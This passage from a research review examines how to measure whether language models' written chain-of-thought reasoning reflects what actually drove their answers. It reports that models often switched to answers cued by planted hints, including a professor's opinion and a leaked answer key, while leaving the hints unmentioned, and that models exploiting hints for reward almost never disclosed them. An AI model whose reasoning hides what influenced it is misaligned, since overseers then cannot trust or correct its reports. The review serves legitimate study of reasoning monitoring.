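A pass also doesn't show that the model reasoned in the order the chain describes. If a chain uses the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia, unlearning that fact may disrupt any computation that relies on it, including one that bears little resemblance to the written argument. FUR can show that a step contains information the model needs, but not that the chain as a whole describes the computation. The results also come only from multiple-choice questions in English, and Tutek and colleagues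 avoided arithmetic because factual knowledge is easier to unlearn.

The two kinds of faithfulness seem to be related. In the training study, improving a model's score on any of Lanham and colleagues' four tests also raised its parametric score on average, although in one of eight cases the increase could have been due to chance. But measures of the two kinds can rank models differently. Zaman and Srivastava applied FUR and their single "..." test to chains that had failed a hint test. Llama-3.2-3B did well on FUR, where at least half of its eligible chains passed in every setting, while Gemma-3-4B did better on the "..." test and worse on FUR.

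They conclude that no single measure fully captures faithfulness. Another, simpler reason to expect different rankings is that the two percentages largely describe different chains. FUR excludes every question on which the chain changes the answer, while the filler test gives credit only when removing the chain changes the answer, which will mostly happen on those excluded questions. A model can therefore score high on one and low on the other without contradiction.

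## Hint tests and unmentioned causes

In a hint test, researchers alter the prompt, let the model reason freely, and then check whether its written reasoning mentions the alteration. When they truncate or corrupt a chain of thought, they instead alter the reasoning text and leave the prompt unchanged.

### The procedure

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a typical case in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They asked DeepSeek-14B, an open reasoning model, a history question about Pope Urban II's discussion of Jerusalem, and it correctly answered that the discussion concerned pilgrimages. When they added a line in which a "Stanford professor" endorsed another option, the reconstruction of trade routes, the model switched to that option. It did not switch when the prompt presented trade routes as the user's own suggestion.

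A hint test repeats this over many questions:

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. The model answers the same question with a hint that points to a different option.
3. The researchers keep the case only if the model has switched to the hinted option.
4. They check whether the reasoning from the hinted run mentions the hint.

The score is a simple share:

score = switched cases whose reasoning mentions the hint / all switched cases

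Suppose a hint changes a model's answers to 30 of 100 questions, and the model's reasoning mentions the hint in 12 of those 30 cases. The score is 12/30, or 40 per cent. The other 70 questions do not count, even those where the model discussed the hint at length and rejected it.

### Early results

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. For one cue, as Barez and colleagues describe it, Turpin's team reordered the options in the prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern. When a cue pointed to a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed arguments for it, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on a suite of tasks.

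In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to two reasoning models, adding six types of hint to questions from MMLU and GPQA. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes three further findings from that study. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions were probably not due to a lack of space. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers increased how often models mentioned hints, but only modestly before the gains levelled off. When such training led a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

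How often a model acknowledges a hint can depend heavily on the type of hint. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. An average over several types may therefore be far from the rate for any one of them.

### Twelve open models

Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine families, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. Five of the hints added text to the prompt, and they switched the answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of those that included them. The sixth hint only moved the target option to position A, and it switched the answer in 186 runs.

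With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of the 10,276 cases. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the variation (R² = 0.07). Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, scored 56.3 and 81.0 per cent.

DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate in Young's study was 74.8 per cent, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier study, and the judge may have used a broader definition of acknowledgement, so the higher rate is not evidence that the model had become more likely to acknowledge the hints it used.

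A model with a high score can still often leave a hint's influence unacknowledged, because the score does not account for how often hints switch the model's answer. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 68.3 per cent of the hints that switched its answer, far more than Seed-1.6-Flash. But hints switched its answer in 44.6 per cent of runs, compared with 22.4 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash. Multiplying the share of runs switched by the share of switches left unacknowledged gives the share of hinted runs in which a hint switched the answer without being acknowledged, which is roughly 14 per cent for both models.

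### Mentioning a hint and admitting its influence

Young also classified the same cases with a second method, with quite different results. This method searched the reasoning for phrases such as "professor believes", counted any match as an acknowledgement, and sent the remaining texts to a panel of three language models. Claude, by contrast, judged for every text whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the reasoning relied on it to reach the answer.

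| Hint | Claim in the prompt | Switched answers | Claude as judge | Phrase search, then panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | the model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | a Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | a tag lists this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | the automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
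| Unethical | unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this option | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Under the phrase search and panel, the overall rate rose from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent, and the sycophancy hint went from the second-lowest rate to the highest. A phrase search would count a text that reads "The professor suggests C, but let me work this out" because it mentions the professor, but a strict judge probably would not, because the text denies relying on him.

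Young's published rates rank the models differently under the two methods, although Young states that the rankings are stable. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh under Claude and first under the other method, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think falls from third to ninth. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young recommends reporting a range and warns against comparing rates from papers that used different classifiers, which is good advice for model rankings too.

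Even with the stricter question, a judge that sees only the text can determine whether it presents the hint as a reason for the answer, but not whether the model needed that part of the text to reach the answer.

The score also depends on which text the researchers search. A reasoning model usually writes private reasoning and then a shorter reply for the user. Young searched by keyword alone and found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the rates were 93 per cent and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), another companion paper, is about this difference.

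Young describes the frequent omission of hints from replies as systematic suppression. Keyword counts cannot establish that, because a short reply leaves out most of what the reasoning contains. Whatever the cause, anyone who reads only the replies will miss most mentions of the hints.

### Which criterion the test checks

The model chose the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it, so the hint was necessary for the hinted answer in that case. A few switches may be accidental, because any edit to a prompt can change the answer when the model is close to undecided. With four options, a model that switched at random would choose the hinted one a third of the time. But such accidents can hardly explain why adding a hint changes a third of all answers to the hinted one.

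The check on the written reasoning tests completeness of reporting only for the hint that the researchers planted. Reasoning that mentions the hint may still omit other influences. The test also excludes cases where the model would have chosen the hinted option anyway, although the hint may have contributed to those answers too.

Neither step alters the reasoning, so a hint test cannot show whether the reasoning was necessary or sufficient for the answer. Two models might both switch to trade routes without mentioning the professor. In one, the hint determines the answer directly and the reasoning has no effect on it. In the other, the hint makes the model favour arguments for trade routes, and those arguments then produce the answer. Deleting the reasoning would change only the second model's answer, but a hint test gives the same result for both. Jia and colleagues call the first case a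 prompt-to-answer shortcut and use the hint test as their main illustration of it, but a model can omit the hint without having taken the shortcut.

Mentioning the hint leaves the same question open. In a selected set of cases from the study by Li and colleagues, 73 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the professor, but they note that this does not show how the cue acted on the model. They list the link from reasoning to answer as an assumption because they had not tested it. They also had GPT-5.4 read 22 cases and identify which answers the hint had changed. It got all 22 right, but so did a rule that used only the final answer, so the reasoning was not needed to detect the change in this experiment.

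*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) also uses the term "hints", but for text that the researchers insert into the model's reasoning, such as a reason to avoid naming Einstein. They then check whether the model leaves him out and whether it discloses why. Because the researchers alter the reasoning itself, a changed output is evidence that the model uses what is written there.

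Training a model to depend on its reasoning may also make it report hints more often. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, rewarded Gemma-3-4B for reasoning whose order mattered. Their score is

F = ℓ(original order) − average of ℓ(shuffled orders)

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token that a frozen copy of the model gives to the final answer after reading the steps in that order. A correct response earned more reward if shuffling its steps made its answer less likely. Nothing in the reward referred to hints, but the trained model acknowledged 34.0 per cent of the hints that changed its answer. The strongest alternative, out of a group that included rewards based on truncation and inserted errors, reached 20.2 per cent. The two properties therefore seem to be related, but only loosely. The model still left out two-thirds of the hints, and other rewards for dependence did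 much less to improve its reporting.

### Flagged reasoning under other tests

In a December 2025 paper, Zaman and Srivastava argue that researchers have read too much into hint tests. A short text has to compress the model's computation, so one that omits a hint may be incomplete but otherwise match the model's reasoning.

They began by reproducing the usual result on three small models, Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3-8B, with questions from ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and StrategyQA. They used three hints:

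- Professor: a sentence attributes the option to a Stanford professor.
- Metadata: an XML tag gives the option as the answer.
- Black squares: squares mark the right answers in some worked examples and the hinted option in the new question.

In every combination of model, task and hint, the hint went unacknowledged in the reasoning in at least 80 per cent (after rounding) of switched cases. For the metadata and black-squares hints, the figure was close to 100 per cent. In two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-32B, the lowest rate was 65 per cent.

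They then ran their "..." version of the filler test and FUR, the unlearning test, on the flagged texts. In both, a text passes if the hinted answer changes. FUR covers fewer texts because it excludes cases in which the reasoning changes the answer. Their counts for ARC-Easy show how widely the results vary:

| Model and hint | Flagged / switched | Passed filler test | Passed unlearning test |
|---|---|---|---|
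| Gemma-3-4B, professor | 1,181 / 1,427 | 531 of 1,181 (45%) | 239 of 711 (34%) |
| Gemma-3-4B, metadata | 2,272 / 2,282 | 427 of 2,272 (19%) | 452 of 1,549 (29%) |
| Gemma-3-4B, black squares | 69 / 69 | 34 of 69 (49%) | 17 of 31 (55%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, professor | 158 / 161 | 61 of 158 (39%) | 54 of 83 (65%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, metadata | 160 / 160 | 76 of 160 (48%) | 43 of 76 (57%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, black squares | 95 / 95 | 58 of 95 (61%) | 33 of 34 (97%) |

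The 97 per cent is a share of the 34 eligible texts, out of 95 flagged, so about a third of the flagged texts in that row passed the unlearning test. Pass rates were much lower elsewhere. On StrategyQA with the professor hint, none of Gemma's 83 flagged texts passed either test. Llama-3.3-70B passed the filler test in only 1 of 471 cases on OpenBookQA with the metadata hint, while Qwen-3-32B passed in 47 of 65 with black squares.

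The counts only partly support the claim that Gemma does better than Llama-3.2-3B on the filler test, because Gemma's pass rate was higher in just three of the nine combinations of task and hint.

Many flagged texts thus contributed to the answer, which the hint test alone could not have shown. But omitting the hint is still a fault in a text that passes the filler test. Passing means that the hint was not enough by itself and that the model needed the reasoning to reach the hinted answer. A text that argues for trade routes without mentioning the professor would pass if the model needed the argument to reach its answer, but a reader would still not know why the model had begun to favour trade routes.

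### Sampling until the hint appears

If reasoning omits a hint because it is a compressed account, another attempt might include it. If the reasoning is really unfaithful, Zaman and Srivastava argue, more attempts should not help. To test this, they had each model answer each hinted question 128 times and defined faithful@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts mentions the hint:

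faithful@k = average over questions of 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of attempts that switched to the hinted answer, m is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Questions with fewer than 32 switched attempts were left out, since 32 was the largest k.

With the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B's average over the three tasks rose to nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and black-squares hints, most curves were nearly flat. The main exceptions were Llama-3.2-3B on StrategyQA and Qwen-3-32B, whose curves rose with both hints. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that models treat a person's recommendation as worth acknowledging, but not a tag or a row of squares.

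A value of 0.9 is less impressive than it looks. Suppose 40 attempts switch to the hinted answer and only 4 of them mention the hint. Faithful@1 is 4/40, or 0.10. For k = 16 the formula gives

1 − C(36, 16) / C(40, 16) = 0.88

A model that leaves out the hint nine times in ten would therefore come close to Gemma's result. Someone who reads only one of its answers will most likely see one that doesn't mention the hint.

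Zaman and Srivastava recognise that faithful@k might only pick out favourable runs. The hint may shape the reasoning every time while the model mentions it only sometimes, or the model may be faithful only occasionally. They concede that faithful@k cannot distinguish these explanations for an individual question, but they give two reasons from the overall pattern to favour the first. They argue that a steady rise with k fits incomplete reporting but not random faithfulness. They also argue that random faithfulness should produce similar growth for every type of hint, whereas the curves rose for the professor hint but not for most of the others.

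Neither reason is convincing. If each attempt has an independent chance p of mentioning the hint, faithful@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which always rises with k. How fast it rises depends on p:

| Chance of a mention in one attempt | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.016 |

Random mentions can therefore produce either a steep curve or a flat one. The results show that the type of hint strongly affects how often a model mentions it, but they do not show what happens when the model does not mention the hint.

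They also offer little support for the paper's suggestion that tight token limits cause much of the apparent unfaithfulness, because Faithful@k increases the number of attempts, not their length. Naming the professor also takes only a few words. Zaman and Srivastava chose Faithful@k because a model with a higher token limit may still stop early, and forcing it to continue could produce unnatural text. They do cite work by Chua and Evans in which models trained to reason at length mentioned hints more often. But the Anthropic study found that the texts that didn't mention the hint were longer, and Young found no consistent relation between a model's typical length and its score.

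### An unreliable judge

For all their figures, Zaman and Srivastava used a language model, gpt-oss-20b, to classify whether a text acknowledges the hint. They compared its labels with their own on 100 switched cases. Only 36 per cent of the texts it labelled as acknowledging the hint did so (precision), and it identified only 31 per cent of the texts that did (recall).

These figures are consistent with the following counts:

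| | Judge: acknowledged | Judge: not acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Humans: acknowledged | 5 | 11 |
| Humans: not acknowledged | 9 | 75 |

The judge agreed with the humans in 80 cases, but would have agreed in 84 if it had always answered "not acknowledged". It gave that answer for 86 texts and the humans gave it for 84, so the headline rate of omissions may be roughly correct even though the individual verdicts are poor. A judge based on GPT-4o was more precise, at 80 per cent, but missed about as many real acknowledgements.

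Wrongly flagged texts could weaken the argument, because a text that passes the filler test may have acknowledged the hint. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated the filler and unlearning tests using only texts with no hint-related words. The results were the same apart from small decreases in a few settings. This answers the objection well for those two tests.

It does not help with faithful@k, where the error that matters is the opposite one, crediting a text with an acknowledgement it lacks. Zaman and Srivastava are less concerned about false credits because they study the flagged texts, but faithful@k counts the credited ones. In the sample of 100, the judge wrongly credited about 11 per cent of the texts that lacked an acknowledgement. If these errors were independent and occurred at that rate, faithful@16 would reach about 0.84 for a model that never acknowledged the hint. The curves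 for the other hints are flat, which rules out an error rate that high for them. But the professor hint gives a model more opportunity to mention the cue without admitting its influence, so the judge's errors could account for part of Gemma's rise.

A written explanation can mention a hint without admitting that the hint influenced the answer. For Qwen-3-32B on OpenBookQA with the professor hint, the judge flagged 55 of 84 switched cases as lacking this admission, although every text contained hint-related words.

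### Direct and indirect effects

Zaman and Srivastava's best evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect comes through each route. The hint may affect the answer directly or by changing the reasoning. To separate the two routes, they combine a prompt from one run with the reasoning from another and measure the probability of the hinted answer.

Suppose the four combinations give these invented probabilities:

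| Prompt | Reasoning | Probability of hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| without hint | from the run without the hint | 0.05 |
| with hint | from the run without the hint | 0.25 |
| without hint | from the run with the hint | 0.60 |
| with hint | from the run with the hint | 0.90 |

The natural direct effect is the change when only the prompt gains the hint and the reasoning stays as it was:

0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20

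The natural indirect effect is the change when only the reasoning is replaced:

0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55

In this case, more of the hint's influence passes through the reasoning than around it, even if the reasoning never mentions the hint. A hint test would have shown only that the reasoning didn't mention it.

The two effects add up to 0.75, which is less than the total effect of 0.90 − 0.05, or 0.85. *MediEncoder* (2026), a statistics paper on mediation analysis, gives the standard definition of the indirect effect, which is measured with the treatment switched on. Here that means keeping the hint in the prompt and replacing only the reasoning, which gives 0.90 − 0.25, or 0.65. Adding the direct effect of 0.20 gives the total of 0.85.

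The difference between the two indirect effects is the interaction described earlier for patching. Here, the clean run is the one with the hint, and the behaviour to explain is the hinted answer. Zaman and Srivastava insert the hinted reasoning into a run without the hint, which is denoising, so their indirect effect is evidence of sufficiency. The standard version tests necessity because it uses noising, removing the hinted reasoning while the hint stays in the prompt.

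With the professor hint, every indirect effect on the hinted answer's probability was reliably different from zero for the three small models, but its size relative to the direct effect varied. The direct effect was larger for Gemma-3-4B on OpenBookQA and ARC-Easy, while the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on StrategyQA and OpenBookQA. The direct effect was usually larger with the metadata hint, which states the answer outright, and the indirect effect was usually larger with the black-squares hint. For Qwen-3-32B, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, so the reasoning written with that hint made the hinted answer less likely.

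Some of the texts show how a hint can affect an answer through reasoning that never mentions it. In one, the model reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that must remain unobstructed. In another, it skipped glaciers and grasslands, which it had considered without the hint, and went on to the hinted option.

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that such reasoning is not purely a rationalisation after the fact. This is plausible, but their measurement does not establish it, because the formula inserts the whole reasoning text, which often includes the model's answer. If the text from the hinted run ends with "so the answer is C", inserting it will make C more likely even if the hint had settled the answer before the model began writing. Repeating the analysis with the stated answer removed would help to show whether the argument influenced the model's answer or the model only copied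 the answer from the text.

They also report that the reasoning lowers the probability of the other options as well as raising that of the hinted one. These are largely the same result. Probabilities add up to 1, so if the model puts nearly all of the probability on the listed options, a gain for one must come almost entirely from the others. The two measures can differ only if the total probability of words that are not options changes.

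### Whether the omission matters

In a short reply to Zaman and Srivastava, Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests may overstate unfaithfulness but say that any notable degree of it remains a dangerous risk. They expect a text to report only the factors that were critical to the answer, not every internal computation. A hint that changed the answer was clearly critical, so by their standard a text that omits it is unfaithful even if every step in the text influenced the model.

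Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether faithfulness includes complete reporting. Zaman and Srivastava accept that the hint test is a useful measure of reporting, but object to treating it as a measure of whether the text matches the computation. Their objection is correct, because the test never intervenes on the text.

For someone overseeing a model, though, incomplete reporting can do as much harm as a false account. A reader can check whether the trade-routes argument is sound, but cannot learn from it that the same model would have answered "pilgrimages" without the professor's hint. That matters most when the reader does not know the answer and has to trust the argument. Knowing that one attempt in ten mentions the professor would not help much, because in ordinary use nobody has planted a hint and the reader does not know what to look for.

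A text can be incomplete in more than one way. Zaman and Srivastava point out that a model may use several routes to an answer, only one of which involves the hint, and describe a route that doesn't. It may instead use a single route that depends on the hint and fail to mention the hint. In the first case, the routes would be redundant, and the text would accurately describe part of the computation. Faithful@k cannot distinguish the two cases. Telling them apart would require an experiment in which the researchers already know which routes are active.

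It is also unclear whether developers should train models to pass hint tests. Zaman and Srivastava discuss an attempt to train models to admit when they exploit flaws in their reward, and note that its final tests closely resembled the training examples. A model trained to pass hint tests might learn to mention planted hints, such as professors' opinions and answer keys, but not the influences that nobody thought to plant.

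## Scores that measure several criteria at once

Necessity tests miss redundant reasoning steps, just as ablation misses one input to an OR gate, and sufficiency tests miss steps that work only in combination. Several researchers have therefore combined the criteria in a single score or a set of related scores. They disagree about how to measure sufficiency, and even about whether it is a good sign.

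### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, which they revised in 2026, rate each sentence of a chain of thought separately. They stop the model just after the sentence, add the words "The final result is", and measure the probability of y*, the answer the model gives after its full reasoning. They do this four times, with the sentence intact or altered and the earlier sentences intact or altered:

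- necessity effect = P(y* | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(y* | earlier steps intact, step altered)
- sufficiency effect = P(y* | earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(y* | earlier steps altered, step altered)
- True-Thinking Score = ½ (|necessity effect| + |sufficiency effect|)

A sentence is altered by shifting each number in it by a random amount of up to 3. If the sentence under test contains no numbers, it is deleted.

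The two effects are the noising and denoising effects defined earlier for patching, but S is now one step and R is the steps before it. The question stays in the prompt throughout.

Suppose a model calculates a result and then checks it by a second method. The check is redundant, and the four probabilities (invented here) might be:

| | Check intact | Check altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
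| Earlier steps intact | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Earlier steps altered | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The score is ½ (0.02 + 0.50) = 0.26. A necessity test alone would give 0.02 and suggest that the model did not use the check. The second row shows that the model does use it when the earlier working is wrong.

"Sufficiency" is weaker here than in the definition used so far, because the check gets credit for any increase in the probability. With only the check intact, the probability is still 0.30 lower than with everything intact, so the check does not fully restore the answer.

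The average also does not show which of the two effects produced it. A step with a necessity effect of 0.50 and a sufficiency effect of 0.02 would score 0.26 as well, although it is indispensable and works only together with earlier steps. Taking absolute values removes the distinction between steps that support the final answer and steps that push the model away from it. Zhao and colleagues do this deliberately because they want to know how much the model uses a step, whether or not the step helps.

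They have some evidence that the sufficiency effect adds information. They averaged a model's activations over high-scoring steps and over steps that scored zero, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. If the score reflects whether the model uses a step, adding this direction to a step that contains an error should make the model follow the error, and subtracting it should make the model disregard the error. On MATH, a set of competition problems, directions derived from the necessity effect alone changed the answer in 10.0 and 41.6 per cent of cases in the two tests. Directions derived from the full score changed it in 38.0 and 62.5 per cent.

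### How many steps score low

Zhao and colleagues call steps with little effect "decorative", and count a step as decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, such steps made up nearly 60 per cent of Qwen3.6-35B's reasoning, about 35 per cent of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30 per cent of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. On problems from AIME, a harder competition, the steps of a 7-billion-parameter model scored about 0.03 on average, and only 6.4 per cent scored above 0.3.

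Most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks of earlier work. In one case, a model simplified a trigonometric expression to cot x and then verified the result. Altering the verification changed the probability of cot x by less than one part in 100 billion, even when the earlier steps were altered too. The model could evidently reach cot x from the question and the altered steps. The objection about easy questions also applies here, because if a model needs no written reasoning, every step will score low, however accurate it is.

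The score also underrates early steps. The model has to answer immediately after the step being tested, so the score misses any influence the step would have had through later ones. An opening step such as "let x be the length of the side" can hardly change an answer forced at that point, though everything that follows may depend on it. Later steps do score higher on average. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss some causal paths.

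They tested the ranking by deleting steps from finished chains and asking the model to answer from the rest. With Nemotron3-Super-120B on MATH, deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, while deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. This is good evidence that the score identifies steps the model doesn't need when it reads the chain. It is weaker evidence about which steps the model needed to write the chain, because the remaining steps may contain results that the model reached only by writing the deleted ones.

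Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 chains from which they had removed half the steps. They claim that this shortened its reasoning on MATH by 66 per cent, with accuracy unchanged at 88 per cent. But by their own figures the length fell from 732 to 488 tokens, a cut of one-third that leaves two-thirds of the original. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the length fell by a fifth and accuracy rose from 76 to 87 per cent.

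### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined necessity and sufficiency by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. For a patient who took a drug and recovered, the probability of necessity is the chance that she would not have recovered without it. For a patient who did not take the drug and stayed ill, the probability of sufficiency is the chance that it would have cured her.

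Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, apply these ideas to written reasoning. (They are a different group from the developers of CRoS.) Let S be a chain of thought, and let S′ be the same chain with one step replaced and everything after it rewritten to follow from the replacement. Then:

- probability of sufficiency = P(right with S | wrong with some other chain)
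- probability of necessity = P(wrong with S′ | right with S)
- probability of both, or PNS = P(right with S and wrong with S′)

Yu and colleagues define sufficiency for the whole chain and necessity for a single step. They judge both against the correct answer, whereas the True-Thinking Score uses the model's own answer. Suppose a slip in the third step leads a model to answer 182 when the correct answer is 180. The third step can have a high True-Thinking Score because the answer 182 depends on it, but Yu and colleagues' procedure does not score the step because the chain never reaches 180. Their measure indicates which steps a correct solution needs, not whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer.

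PNS combines two outcomes that no single run can show. Suppose S gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time and S′ gives it 50 per cent of the time. PNS could then be anything from 0.30 to 0.50, depending on how far the successes overlap. One way to settle on a value is to assume that replacing a step with a wrong one never turns a wrong answer into a right one, which gives

PNS = P(right with S) − P(right with S′) = 0.30

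That assumption can fail when the original step was itself a mistake. The alternative, which Yu and colleagues use in practice, is to consider only chains that always give the right answer. In that case

PNS = 1 − P(right with S′)

This now tests only necessity, because the method has already assumed sufficiency. Zhao and colleagues make a similar objection, pointing out that Yu and colleagues never alter the steps before the one they are testing.

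The formula leads to a procedure for shortening chains:

1. Check that the full chain produces the correct answer. One success is enough.
2. For each step in order, have a model write a replacement with a different meaning and continue to an answer. Do this several times.
3. Have another model rate each new chain for its logic and coherence as well as its answer. The step's score is 1 minus the average rating.
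4. Keep the step if its score is above a chosen threshold, and delete it otherwise.

If eight of ten rewritten chains are sound and the other two fail completely, the step scores 0.2 and will probably be removed. The low score shows that the model can reason soundly without the step, but it may still have relied on the step in the original chain.

On MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, the procedure shortened one reasoning model's chains from 743 to 201 tokens, and accuracy rose from 87.6 to 94.3 per cent. But the procedure uses the correct answers, so the gain does not show that the model would do better on new questions.

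Yu and colleagues also used pruned chains as examples in prompts. This cut DeepSeek-V3's reasoning on MATH-500 from 599 to 137 tokens and raised its accuracy from 93.2 to 96.2 per cent, but it lowered the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-72B from 84.0 to 81.2 per cent. The prompts also told the models to leave out redundant steps, so the examples may account for only part of the reduction in length.

Fine-tuning allowed a fairer comparison, because they trained the same models on 1,229 chains with and without pruning. The results on MATH-500 were:

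| Model | Before training | Trained on full chains | Trained on pruned chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1,442 tokens, 76.4% | 1,457 tokens, 81.6% | 912 tokens, 78.2% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 1,325 tokens, 84.6% | 1,446 tokens, 82.8% | 1,041 tokens, 91.7% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 1,744 tokens, 85.8% | 2,043 tokens, 59.8% | 1,031 tokens, 86.7% |

Pruning shortened the reasoning in every case, and accuracy ended slightly or clearly higher than it started. Only the first model did better with full chains.

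### Removing one sentence or showing one alone

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026), both at the Indian Institute of Information Technology Allahabad, offer a test that needs no access to a model's probabilities, so they could apply it to commercial systems. Their results need more caution than most because they name no peer-reviewed venue and supply their code and the models' raw responses only on request.

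They remove one sentence of the reasoning at a time and ask for the answer again. They then show the model one sentence at a time without the others. This gives two rates and a combined score:

- necessity = share of sentences whose removal changes the answer
- sufficiency = share of sentences that give the same answer when shown alone
- score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

Suppose a chain has six sentences, two of which change the answer when removed and one of which gives the answer alone. Its score is 2/6 × 5/6, or 0.28, where 5/6 is the share of sentences that don't give the answer alone. A low score is called "rigidity", meaning the answer stays the same whatever happens to the reasoning.

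They tested 16 models on up to six tasks. These are some of their results for judging whether film reviews are positive or negative, and for GSM8K:

| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Reviews: score | GSM8K: necessity | GSM8K: sufficiency | GSM8K: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 0.869 | 87.5% | 1.7% | 0.860 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 0.222 | 91.3% | 5.7% | 0.861 |
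| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 0.013 | 4.8% | 88.7% | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 0.000 | 8.8% | 80.3% | 0.017 |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most frontier models write decorative reasoning, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models use their steps.

The figures for o4-mini are hard to believe. Given the review and one sentence of its own reasoning, the model matched its original answer 1.6 per cent of the time. Random guessing between positive and negative would match it about half the time. It seems much more likely that many of the model's replies contained no answer the scoring program could read than that it reversed its judgement almost every time.

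Errors of this kind can be large. An early version of the program misread Claude Opus's answers on a news-classification task, and correcting it reduced the measured necessity from 73 to 3.5 per cent. The claim that Kimi-K2.5 cannot judge reviews without written reasoning has a similar problem, because the model's accuracy without reasoning was between 0 and 3 per cent, far below chance.

The claim about reinforcement learning is also weak. The paper lists DeepSeek-R1-32B as trained by reinforcement learning, but it is a Qwen model that learned by imitating the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Because xAI has not disclosed how Grok-4 was trained, the paper used the behavior of its reasoning mode to classify it as not trained by reinforcement learning, which makes the argument partly circular. In *RFEval*, adding reinforcement learning lowered the faithfulness score, although that benchmark defines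 faithfulness differently.

Redundancy could explain many of the low scores, but Basu and Chakraborty reject this. They reason that necessity can be at most 1/k if a model has k independent routes to an answer. From GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1 per cent, they infer that it would need at least 1,000 routes to judge a film review, which is absurd. But their inequality sets an upper limit on k, so it implies at most 1,000 routes, and two can be enough to reduce necessity to zero.

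### Whether single-step sufficiency is a good sign

In the True-Thinking Score, a step gains credit when it can produce the answer with little help. In the rigidity study, it loses credit for the same thing. The difference is clearest when every effect is either 0 or 1 and both formulas apply to a single step:

| Role of the step | Necessity | Raises the chance of the answer when other steps are altered | Gives the answer when shown alone | True-Thinking Score | Rigidity study's score |
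|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works only with other steps | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Duplicates another step | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Carries the answer by itself | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Adds nothing, because the question is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, a step on which the answer entirely depends gets the highest possible True-Thinking Score and the lowest possible score in the rigidity study.

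Basu and Chakraborty have in mind sequential reasoning, where each step builds on the last and none can produce the answer alone. This is reasonable to expect of long calculations, but a reviewer may call a film slow, dull and badly acted, and any one of these remarks would justify the verdict "negative". A text that lists all three could describe the model's reasoning accurately and would still score zero.

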